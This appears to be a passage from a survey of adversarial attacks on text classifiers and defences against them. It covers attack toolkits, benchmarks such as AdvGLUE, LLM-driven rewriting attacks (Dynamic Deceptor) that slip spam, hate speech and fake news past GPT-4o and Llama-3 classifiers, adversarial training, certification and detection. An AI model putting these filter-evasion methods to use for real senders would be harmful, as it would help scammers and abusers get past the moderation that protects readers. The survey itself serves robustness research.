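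*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) describes a program that collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from text written by people, which suggests that visible edits are common in messages meant for human readers.

Researchers should ask raters whether this attacker's message is still offensive, because the attack can work even if the text is ungrammatical or readers suspect it was altered, as long as the insult remains. Gil and colleagues asked this about their altered toxic comments, and people still recognised nearly all the insults.

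Other attackers need people to believe their text. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a post on Dyrmishi's website, contrasts a scam message that begins "You have win the lottery" with a fluent version. Both may get past a filter, but most people would hesitate over the first. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fake news story that fooled a detector after an attack changed a name in it to "Donald Hobo", though few readers would take the story seriously with that name in it.

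Whether the same altered texts count as valid can therefore depend on what the attacker needs. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, about 72% of altered texts kept their label, which matters to an attacker who only needs to be understood. A scammer also needs to avoid suspicion, and only about 40% of altered texts did. If the two properties were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would have both, compared with 70% of the originals.

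## Toolkits, benchmarks and fair comparison of attacks

Anyone comparing two attacks needs to run them on the same model and texts, under the same constraints. Early papers seldom made this possible. Most researchers wrote separate code for each attack and tested it on their own sample of texts. Some released no code, so other teams had to rebuild the attack and guess the details the paper left out.

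### Building an attack from parts

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, addressed this with a Python library that makes the four parts of an attack interchangeable. In the library, TextFooler is this combination:

| Part | TextFooler's version |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Transformation (the permitted edits) | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
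| Constraints | Minimum word similarity, same part of speech, minimum sentence similarity, no changes to function words, no second change to the same word, no changes to the premise in entailment |
| Search method | Greedy, starting with the word whose deletion matters most |

If researchers replace only an attack's search method, they can attribute any change in the success rate to the search. Replacing only TextFooler's goal, for example with "change every word of the output", turns it into an attack on translation systems.

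In a second paper, *TextAttack: Lessons Learned in Designing Python Frameworks for NLP*, Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) explain how the library runs the same attack on many kinds of model. The user writes a short wrapper that takes a list of texts and returns the model's outputs, and the attack accesses the model only through this wrapper.

The library also stores the model's outputs, because some search methods query the same texts repeatedly. Against BERT on SST, the genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per text, and 736 of them could be served from stored outputs. For the particle swarm attack, the figure was 3,080 of 3,745. For these attacks, a paper that counts every query will report about four to six times as many as one that counts only new texts.

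The first release included ready-made versions, called recipes, of 16 published attacks. Running two recipes on the same model is fairer than comparing figures from two papers, but each recipe keeps its own constraints. BAE's recipe requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 between sentence embeddings, TextFooler's threshold is equivalent to 0.88, and BERT-Attack's is 0.2. The recipes for PWWS and the particle swarm attack don't check sentence similarity.

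Even the same attack can give different results in different code:

| Attack, target and dataset | Success in the original paper | Success in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT, MR | 86.7% | 88.7% |
| TextFooler, BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| BAE, BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| Particle swarm, BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |
| Genetic attack, LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |

The particle swarm attack had more candidate words in TextAttack, and the genetic attack had a stricter language-model check. The target models were also separately trained copies. A new attack that beats an old paper's figure by five points may therefore be no better than the old attack.

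### Other toolkits

OpenAttack offers a similar range of attacks. According to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), it adds attacks that rewrite whole sentences, support for Chinese, and parallel processing to speed up slow attacks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) calls TextAttack's design stricter and OpenAttack's more flexible, and notes that both now support English and Chinese. It also lists two English-only toolkits for other tasks: SeqAttack, for models that find names in text, and RobustQA, for question answering.

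*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts less emphasis on attacks that search. Most of its edits are fixed transformations that do not depend on the model's answers, such as typing errors, scanning errors and back-translation. Twenty suit any task and 60 suit particular tasks. People rated the plausibility and grammar of each transformation, and the toolkit uses these ratings to indicate how far to trust each result. It can also test a model on part of a dataset, such as the longest fifth of the texts. For attacks that query the model, it uses 16 TextAttack recipes.

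Gui and colleagues tested 95 models and systems on 6,903 altered datasets. Almost all did much worse than on the original data, and BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on some tasks, including entailment. The researchers conclude that most of the models are almost unusable in practice, but the results do not support this because they do not show how often such alterations occur in the texts a deployed model receives.

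Robustness Gym, another 2021 toolkit, lets users run transformations on their own models. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, group it with the other three toolkits and warn that none of them can guarantee valid examples. They cite an attack in which only 65.5% of the altered sentences were valid.

New users should check when a toolkit was last updated. In July 2024, the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dated the last change to OpenAttack's code to 20 July 2023.

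### Search methods under equal conditions

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) used TextAttack to compare search methods while keeping the permitted edits and constraints fixed. They took candidate words from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet. Replacements had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the altered text had to reach a similarity score of 0.9. No search could change the same word twice.

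The searches differ greatly in how many queries they need. Suppose a text has 20 replaceable words with five candidates each. TextFooler's search needs at most 20 queries to rank the words and 100 to try the candidates. A full greedy search reconsiders every unchanged word at each step, so it tries 100 candidates, then 95, then 90, and so on, for a total of up to 1,050 queries. A beam search that keeps eight texts at each step needs up to 7,700.

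The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
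| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The candidate words and constraints made a bigger difference than the search method. TextFooler's search succeeded more often with candidate words from HowNet than particle swarm search did with either of the other sources, and it used a small fraction of the queries. On MR's short reviews, where there is less to search, every search method succeeded between 17.0% and 21.8% of the time with embedding candidates.

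Full greedy search beat genetic search on Yelp with all three sources of candidate words, and it used much less computation. Earlier tests found genetic search better under equal constraints, but their greedy searches ranked the words once and kept to that order, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Particle swarm search also looks better when it is compared with a weak greedy search. With WordNet candidates, it beat PWWS by 16.7 points but beam search by only 7.6.

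Beam search also changed fewer words. On the Yelp reviews that every method attacked successfully with WordNet candidates, it changed 4.46% of the words, compared with 9.67% for the particle swarm and 9.38% for ranking by deletion.

Yoo and colleagues then gave every search the same query limit, which they varied up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for MR and SNLI. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches did best with few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm did worse. On SNLI's short sentences, ranking the words often wasted queries. With embedding candidates, ranking by deletion averaged 22 queries on SNLI, while full greedy search averaged 7 and succeeded slightly more often.

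They recommend ranked searches for long texts or when time is short, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two. If the amount of computation does not matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization for long texts too.

### Fresh attacks and fixed tests

To compare models instead of attacks, a tester can either attack each model afresh or give every model the same collection of adversarial examples.

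An attack run separately on each model searches for that model's own weaknesses. The results overstate robustness if the search misses adversarial examples that exist, and understate it if many of the examples it finds are invalid. The attack also produces a new set of examples for each new model, which people would have to check.

With a fixed collection, people need to check the examples only once, and every model is tested on the same ones. But examples that fooled an older model may not fool a newer one, even if the newer one has other weaknesses. On IMDB, for example, TextFooler fooled BERT on most reviews when it attacked BERT directly, but the examples it made to fool an LSTM barely affected BERT. A fixed test built from the LSTM examples would therefore have made BERT look far more robust than it was.

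A fixed test can also make the older model look worse than it is. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 texts correctly and an attack finds valid adversarial examples for 100 of them. If those 100 examples become the benchmark, the model scores 0% on it, although its accuracy under that attack is 90%.

### AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues built a fixed test called AdvGLUE from five tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests.

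| Task | What the model decides | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 422 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 304 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 1,864 |

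The examples come from 14 methods. Five edit words: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, the sememe-based particle swarm attack, and CompAttack, a new white-box attack that combines several kinds of edit. Three rewrite sentences: SCPN, the white-box attack T3, and the AdvFever rephrasing rules. Two add distractions, such as random web addresses or the phrase "and true is true". The other four are existing collections of examples written by people or made from handwritten rules, including Jia and Liang's distractors.

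For the eight methods that edit words or rewrite sentences, the process was as follows:

1. Take texts from GLUE's development sets and attack three targets: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that vote together.
2. Keep only examples that fool all three.
3. Discard word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. For sentence-level attacks, keep the examples with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original.
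4. Show each remaining example to five crowdworkers, all of whom have labelled at least 85% of a training batch correctly. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

Wang and colleagues exempted the distractions and the existing collections from this filtering because they considered them valid already.

The paper's detailed figures do not support the claim in its abstract that around 90% of the generated examples changed the original meaning or misled the annotators. The automatic filters removed about 60–80% of the examples, many because they failed to fool all three targets. Of the rest, about 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20–30% because they chose a different label.

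At the middle of each range, the automatic filters would remove 70 of every 100 examples. People would then accept 12 of the remaining 30 and reject about 18, or 60%. That rejection rate is still high, but nobody checked whether the other 70 examples were valid.

The next table gives success rates before and after all the filtering, averaged over the three targets.

| Attack | SST-2, before | SST-2, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
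|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.38% | 8.97% | 61.50% | 1.55% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.77% | 4.04% | 65.02% | 2.58% |
| Particle swarm | 89.08% | 8.29% | 78.45% | 3.48% |
| TextBugger | 88.08% | 8.85% | 69.35% | 8.94% |
| SCPN | 65.37% | 6.88% | 87.73% | 6.75% |
| T3 | 97.69% | 10.45% | 91.23% | 3.41% |

On MNLI, T3 had the highest success rate before filtering and TextBugger had the highest afterwards. Wang and colleagues call TextBugger the most effective attack overall, although T3 did better than TextBugger on SST-2 and QNLI. TextBugger probably does well on MNLI because a misspelling usually leaves the relation between two sentences intact, while a poor synonym can change it.

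Here are the average scores of the large versions of six models:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |

For most texts, the attacks produced no example that passed the filters, so these drops do not mean that an attacker could reduce BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts to 34% with valid examples. TextFooler, for instance, produced a valid example for about 9% of the SST-2 sentences that its targets had classified correctly, so a model that failed on all of those would still be right on the other 91%.

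BERT and RoBERTa were also at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues had chosen most of the examples because they had fooled other trained copies of those models. ELECTRA was not one of the targets but scored even lower than RoBERTa, so many of the examples must transfer between models.

### Template tests and human-written examples

Two of AdvGLUE's sources, CheckList and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), take different approaches to finding a model's weaknesses.

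A CheckList tester first decides which abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or the order of events, then writes templates that generate many test cases for each. A template for the order of events might produce "I used to hate this director, but now I love her films". In one AdvGLUE case, Tony and Marilyn were both executives until Marilyn became an assistant, and the model must decide whether the text gives Tony's profession.

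These tests do not depend on any model's errors, so they do not favour models that differ from an earlier target. A failure also points to a particular weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, however, experts have to write the templates, which rarely work for other tasks.

For ANLI, people wrote entailment examples to fool a model. The researchers trained a stronger model with those examples, and people then wrote harder ones to try to fool it. The writers could use any kind of reasoning, so their examples can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to write a template for. But it can be hard to tell which ability the model lacked, and Wang and colleagues note that paid writers tend to take shortcuts, which reduces variety.

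ANLI's examples are new sentences, not altered versions of texts the model had classified correctly, so they are not adversarial in the strict sense used for the other attacks. They were the hardest part of AdvGLUE for most of the models. DeBERTa, for example, scored 74.87% on TextBugger's misspellings, 65.07% on TextFooler's examples, 45.08% on CheckList's tests and 22.80% on ANLI's examples.

### Scoring attacks on credibility classifiers

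BODEGA is a framework for testing attacks on classifiers that assess a text's credibility, such as fake-news detectors. Organisers used its score in the CheckThat! 2024 shared task, in which teams competed to produce adversarial examples. As *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* explains, attackers aimed to change the classifier's prediction while keeping the text as similar as possible to the original. The final score is the average of the scores for every attacked text.

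This makes it harder for an attack to score well by changing texts beyond recognition. Suppose a failed attempt scores 0 and a successful one scores the changed text's similarity to the original. An attack that succeeds on 90 of 100 texts with a similarity of 0.4 would average 0.36. One that succeeds on 60 texts with a similarity of 0.8 would average 0.48 and rank higher.

A combined score is only as reliable as its similarity measure, and the automatic measures in this task agreed poorly with human judgement.

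### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without special training, from a prompt that describes the task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than smaller models on AdvGLUE but lost accuracy on its successor, AdvGLUE++. They may have done better on AdvGLUE partly because its examples were selected to fool BERT and RoBERTa and transfer poorly to other models. AdvGLUE's development examples are also public, so later models may have seen them in training.

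Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B afresh on four tasks: detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Their attacker sees only the predicted label. In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one language model plays several roles:

1. It explains why the target might have given the text its label.
2. It uses the explanation to write instructions for changing the text.
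3. It follows the instructions and rewrites the text.
4. It rates the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10.

If the label has not changed or the similarity is too low, the program revises the instructions and tries again, for up to eight rounds. A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, skips the explanation and uses fixed instructions. Attacking GPT-4o cost about 7 cents per text with the dynamic version and 1.5 cents with the static one.

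| Dataset | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 63.54% | 73.96% | 51.51% | 25.25% |
| Second spam dataset | 61.28% | 75.42% | 47.36% | 44.06% |
| Hate speech | 98.88% | 89.66% | 96.81% | 92.00% |
| Toxic comments | 86.00% | 60.00% | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| Fake news | 100.00% | 100.00% | 65.48% | 63.10% |

The high rates for hate speech and toxic comments are weak evidence that the models made errors. In one published example, the attack was instructed to remove the hateful language from a tweet and make it respectful. The rewritten tweet replaced an insult with "this person", so it was reasonable for the target model to stop labelling it hateful. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many altered texts were less aggressive than the originals. In a fake-news example, the attack replaced the claim that a congressman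 was "responsible for" a loan guarantee with the different claim that he "supported" it, which might be true.

The spam results are more convincing, because a message can lose its suspicious wording and still serve the spammer. One attack turned an urgent request to call a phone number into a polite note about billing changes that asked the reader to call the same number. But other altered messages had placeholders that an attacker would have to replace with the real links and phone numbers.

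No human raters checked the labels, and the language models' similarity scores were unreliable. Llama-3-70B gave its altered hate-speech texts an average similarity of 7.7 out of 10, while the Universal Sentence Encoder gave them 0.10 out of 1. Some of the static attack's texts against Llama-3-70B kept only fragments of the original and still received high scores.

The examples also fooled other classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. Sultana and colleagues take this as evidence of strong transfer, but the hate speech and toxic comment examples may have changed the other classifiers' labels only because the offensive content was gone.

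Sultana and colleagues also tested PromptAttack, an earlier method that prompts a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase. It succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on any dataset. This suggests that such edits rarely fool GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B when the attacker does not adapt them to the target's answers. The result is weaker evidence about attacks like TextFooler, which use the target's probabilities to find damaging replacements, because the study limited its attacker to labels.

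Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, so none of these success rates is a substitute for testing the strongest models of 2026.

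## Training and certifying classifiers against word and character edits

The obvious fix for a classifier that fails on altered texts is to train it on such texts. Word recognisers and shared codes guard only against typos, and retraining on distractors helps only with similar distractors. Adversarial training is more general, because it can use any attack that is fast enough to run during training. Certification instead proves that no edit in a stated set can change a prediction.

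### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is still learning. The aim is to find parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, including $x$ itself. Finding the worst version of every text would take too long, so the program instead uses whatever version a quick attack finds.

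Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip as the quick attack. They flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, choosing all the flips from a single backward pass instead of computing new gradients after each one. They then attacked the trained models on AG News with the slower beam search. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of all test stories that each model still classified correctly.

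| Added during training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Character changes chosen without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Training on HotFlip's examples helped most and slightly lowered the error on unaltered news. But the attack still fooled the retrained model on more than two-thirds of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the stronger search at test time. They trained and tested with flips alone, so the results do not show whether the model also resists insertions and deletions.

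### Adding noise to embeddings

The noise method comes from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016). A one-hot vector cannot change by a tiny amount and still stand for a word, but an embedding can move by any amount. The method therefore shifts the embeddings and never produces an altered text. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) explains that the program estimates the worst shift by treating the loss as linear around the embeddings. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $\epsilon$ is the permitted length of the shift, the worst shift is

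$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, and a permitted length of 0.1, the shift is (0.06, −0.08). The estimated rise in loss is 0.06 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.05. Computing the shift takes only one extra backward pass per batch. The 2016 paper also describes a version for unlabelled texts, called virtual adversarial training.

*FreeLB* (2019) applied the idea to large language-understanding models. A stronger way to find the noise is to take several small gradient steps and pull the result back whenever it exceeds the permitted length. FreeLB trains on more varied noise than that multi-step method, without extra computation.

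FreeLB was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, which it did on several benchmarks, but it also gives some protection against attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler as 10.3% after ordinary training, 29.0% with FreeLB and 45.3% with a later version, FreeLB++. All three models scored between 92% and 94% on unaltered reviews.

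These gains are surprising because most of the noise does not correspond to any word. One possible reason is that training with noise makes a model less sensitive to any small shift in a word's representation, and substituting a close synonym causes a fairly small shift. HotFlip's character flips can move the representation much further, which may be why noise helped less in Ebrahimi and colleagues' test.

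### Conflicting results for synonyms

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to train a classifier on adversarial examples generated in advance by synonym substitution. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under attack on the MR dataset from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues, in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found no significant gain on the same dataset.

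Both teams attacked the training reviews, added the successful examples to the data and trained BERT again. But Morris and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, while the earlier paper gives a single figure. On 1,000 test reviews, a gain of 7.2 points is too large to be explained by the choice of reviews, but it could still come from ordinary variation between trained models. When TextAttack's developers reran TextFooler against their own copy of BERT, the success rate on AG News also differed from the original by 7.2 points, although nobody had tried to make that copy more robust.

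Morris and colleagues also tried training on examples from their tightened attack. That attack succeeds on about a tenth of MR reviews, so it supplies far fewer examples.

Even in the favourable result, BERT misclassified more than four in five reviews. In both experiments, the adversarial examples were generated from the model before retraining, and the attack could then search the retrained model for weaknesses. HotFlip's training generated new examples for every batch, so they targeted the model as it changed.

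The number of permitted synonyms probably also matters. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed each word at most eight substitutes, while TextFooler considers up to 50. In the paper's tests, adding altered texts to the training data raised accuracy under attack from 8% to 35% on IMDB and from 41% to 71% on SNLI. SNLI's short sentences have far fewer possible versions, so the added texts cover more of them.

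### Why surviving an attack proves little

If ten words in a review have five synonyms each, the review has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible versions. Jia and colleagues calculate that a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions under their rules, and that one review has 10²⁷¹. TextFooler tries about a thousand versions, so it can easily miss any that would fool the model.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four easily confused kinds of accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 sentences correctly, a nominal accuracy of 85%. If an attack fails on 700 of those, the adversarial accuracy is 70%. If an exhaustive search shows that 650 are safe from every permitted edit, the exhaustive accuracy is 65%, and if a proof method can confirm 600 of them, the verified accuracy is 60%.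 The true robustness lies between the adversarial and verified figures, because an attack can miss harmful edits and a valid proof method can fail to confirm that a safe sentence is safe.

Exhaustive search is possible for very small cases. Huang and colleagues count 2,951 versions of "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three neighbouring-key typos. Such searches exposed weaknesses in adversarially trained models. Longer texts and larger sets of edits need a method that covers all the versions without listing them.

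### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose a word and its permitted substitutes have the embeddings (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3). The first number always lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.1, 0.3]. If the next step of the network multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by −1 and adds the results, its output is

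- at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5
- at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

If the model answers "positive" whenever this output is above 0, no permitted substitute can change the answer. Once the program has the ranges, the calculation takes the same time for three substitutes as for three thousand. For a whole text, the program does this at every position at once, so the result covers every combination of substitutes.

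The range is wider than necessary, because the three embeddings give only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The lower bound of 0.5 comes from pairing 0.4 with 0.3, and no word in the list has both values. A proof that succeeds with the wider range is still valid, but the extra width can make a proof fail for a model that is robust.

The ranges also get looser from layer to layer, because the method does not track how the numbers depend on each other. If $x$ lies in [0, 1], then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no IBP result for BERT because the ranges grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

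Jia and colleagues extended the method to the operations inside LSTMs and attention layers. To multiply two ranges, for example, the program multiplies their endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest products. The ranges [−1, 2] and [3, 4] give −4, −3, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8].

A model trained in the ordinary way usually has ranges too wide to prove much. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to have narrow ones, by minimising

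$$(1 - \kappa) \, f(z, \theta) + \kappa \, u(z, \theta)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss on example $z$, $u$ is the upper bound on the loss over all permitted versions, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. Training starts with ranges of zero width and gradually expands them to full size. The models also learn to transform the pre-trained embeddings so that each word and its substitutes fit into a tighter box.

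The resulting models were 75% accurate under attack on both IMDB and SNLI, compared with 35% on IMDB and 71% on SNLI for models trained on added examples. The 75% was measured against altered texts that a search found, so the share of texts for which the model is proved robust cannot be higher.

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to a fixed number of edits, such as three typos in a sentence. A box around the embeddings would be wasteful here, since it would also include texts in which every letter had changed. They instead consider each single edit and exaggerate it. If the attacker may make two edits, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the embedded texts after each edit alone, and $x$ is the original, then the text with both edits is

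$$x + (p_1 - x) + (p_2 - x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x + 2(p_1 - x)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x + 2(p_2 - x)\big]$$

The doubly edited text is therefore halfway between two exaggerated single edits. The program runs only the original and the exaggerated single edits through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest values, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. Huang and colleagues report that their shallow CNNs gained much verified accuracy with little loss of nominal accuracy.

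The loss of accuracy on unaltered text was larger in Bouri and Saoud's comparison. On unaltered IMDB reviews, IBP training lowered a CNN's accuracy from 89.7% to 81.7% and that of a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, from 89.1% to 77.6%, but accuracy under three attacks rose from below 3% to about 76% for the CNN and 68% for the BiLSTM. On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, the BiLSTM's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

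### Voting over random synonyms

SAFER, a 2020 method, is a form of randomised smoothing. It makes many random copies of a text, replacing each word with one drawn from that word's list of synonyms, and outputs the label the model gives most often to these copies. It works with networks of any depth because it uses only their outputs.

An attacker who swaps a word changes the list from which the copies draw. If the old and new lists mostly overlap, most of the copies could have come from either text, so the vote cannot shift far. Suppose all lists are equally long and $o_i$ is the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and that of any permitted substitute. With two labels, if the original label has a share $p$ of the votes, it must still win whenever

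$$p - \Big(1 - \prod_i o_i\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the product runs over the words the attacker changes. If the lists always share nine words out of ten and the attacker changes two words, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A label with 80% of the votes keeps at least 80 − 19 = 61%, so the prediction is safe. With five changed words the product is about 0.59, the guaranteed share drops to 39% and the proof fails.

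The program estimates $p$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also has to run the model many times for each text.

Larger lists overlap more, which makes proofs easier, but they also connect words with unrelated meanings. Jones and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when grouping words that share typos. According to the 2022 paper that introduced CISS, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82% as its settings are adjusted to favour robustness. CISS reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, about seven points above the next best method on each.

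### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the substitutions on the defender's list, so a typo, an inserted word, a paraphrase or an unlisted synonym could still change the classifier's prediction. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* that a defender usually does not know which substitutions an attacker will use.

This limit may explain why SAFER's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler is only 9.5% in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, slightly below the 10.3% of an undefended BERT. TextFooler's candidate lists are long, so its edits can easily fall outside the set that SAFER's proof covers.

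The lists of allowed substitutes can also include words that change the meaning of the text. Jia and colleagues based their lists on those of the genetic attack, whose language-model filter can miss such changes. They fixed each word's list in advance because, in the original attack, one swap could permit or forbid another, which left no clearly defined set of swaps to prove robustness against.

If substituting a listed word changes the correct answer, the certificate proves that the model will get the altered text wrong. For example, an entailment model certified against replacing "kid" with "girl" must answer "entailment" for both versions, even if the premise does not mention a girl. Training for such certificates can therefore raise a model's certified accuracy while making it overstable.

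### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how fast the model's output can change. A growth bound matrix $M$ gives, for each output $i$ and input number $j$, the steepest slope that can occur anywhere in the permitted range. If an edit changes the input numbers by $\delta_j$, then

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} \, |\delta_j|$$

With steepest slopes of 2 and 1 and changes of 0.1 and 0.2, the output can move by at most 0.4. If the score started 0.5 above the decision boundary, the label cannot change. During training, the program adds up the entries of $M$ and penalises a high total. Training the BiLSTM this way took 25 seconds per pass through IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

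Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB. Their results give the same number as the accuracy under the particle swarm attack, so it is the share of reviews on which that search failed. A failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. Their formula for the BiLSTM covers only one step of the network, but changing a word early in a review affects every later step, so a certificate would have to track the change through to the label.

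A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalises how quickly the slopes themselves change. It adds a second term to the bound:

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} \, |\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} \, |\delta_j| \, |\delta_k|$$

The paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness, but for the same model the extra term can only loosen the bound. The first term is enough by itself because $M$ already covers the steepest slope anywhere. A second term would help if the first used the slope at the original text instead. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore come from its effect on training.

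The headline result is 90.7% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, again under the particle swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. The two figures appear to have different denominators, because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the model had already classified correctly, whereas the 2025 paper describes a random sample of test texts. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its accuracy on unaltered text makes the two methods comparable.

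| Model and dataset | Earlier method, unaltered | Earlier method, attacked | S-GBT, unaltered | S-GBT, attacked (correct texts only) | S-GBT, attacked (all texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

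If the 2025 figures count all texts, the newer method is worse in every row. The same calculation reverses the published advantage for the other two attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack.

Both papers tested standard attacks, not ones designed to get around the defence. This is a serious gap because Bouri and Saoud say that low sensitivity makes it hard for a search to find damaging edits. When a model's scores barely change, TextFooler or a particle swarm has little to guide its search, even if some combination of synonyms would still change the label. An attacker who knew this could build the examples on an undefended model and test whether they also fool the defended one.

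### Detecting substituted words

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect altered texts before trusting its answer. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, whose training task resembles a synonym attack. During training, one network replaced some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second, the discriminator, learned to tell which words were replacements.

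RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

1. The discriminator gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the classifier on the original input and on the masked version.
4. It squares the change in the classifier's confidence in its first answer, and flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold, normally 0.09. This corresponds to a change of 0.3.

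In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT switched its label from "Sci/Tech" to "World" with 54% confidence. Masking the suspicious tokens restored "Sci/Tech" at 96%, leaving at most 4% for "World". The probability of "World" therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the square of that change is at least 0.25, well above the threshold. Masking a few odd words in an unaltered text usually changes the probabilities much less, because those words are often names rather than the words that determine the label.

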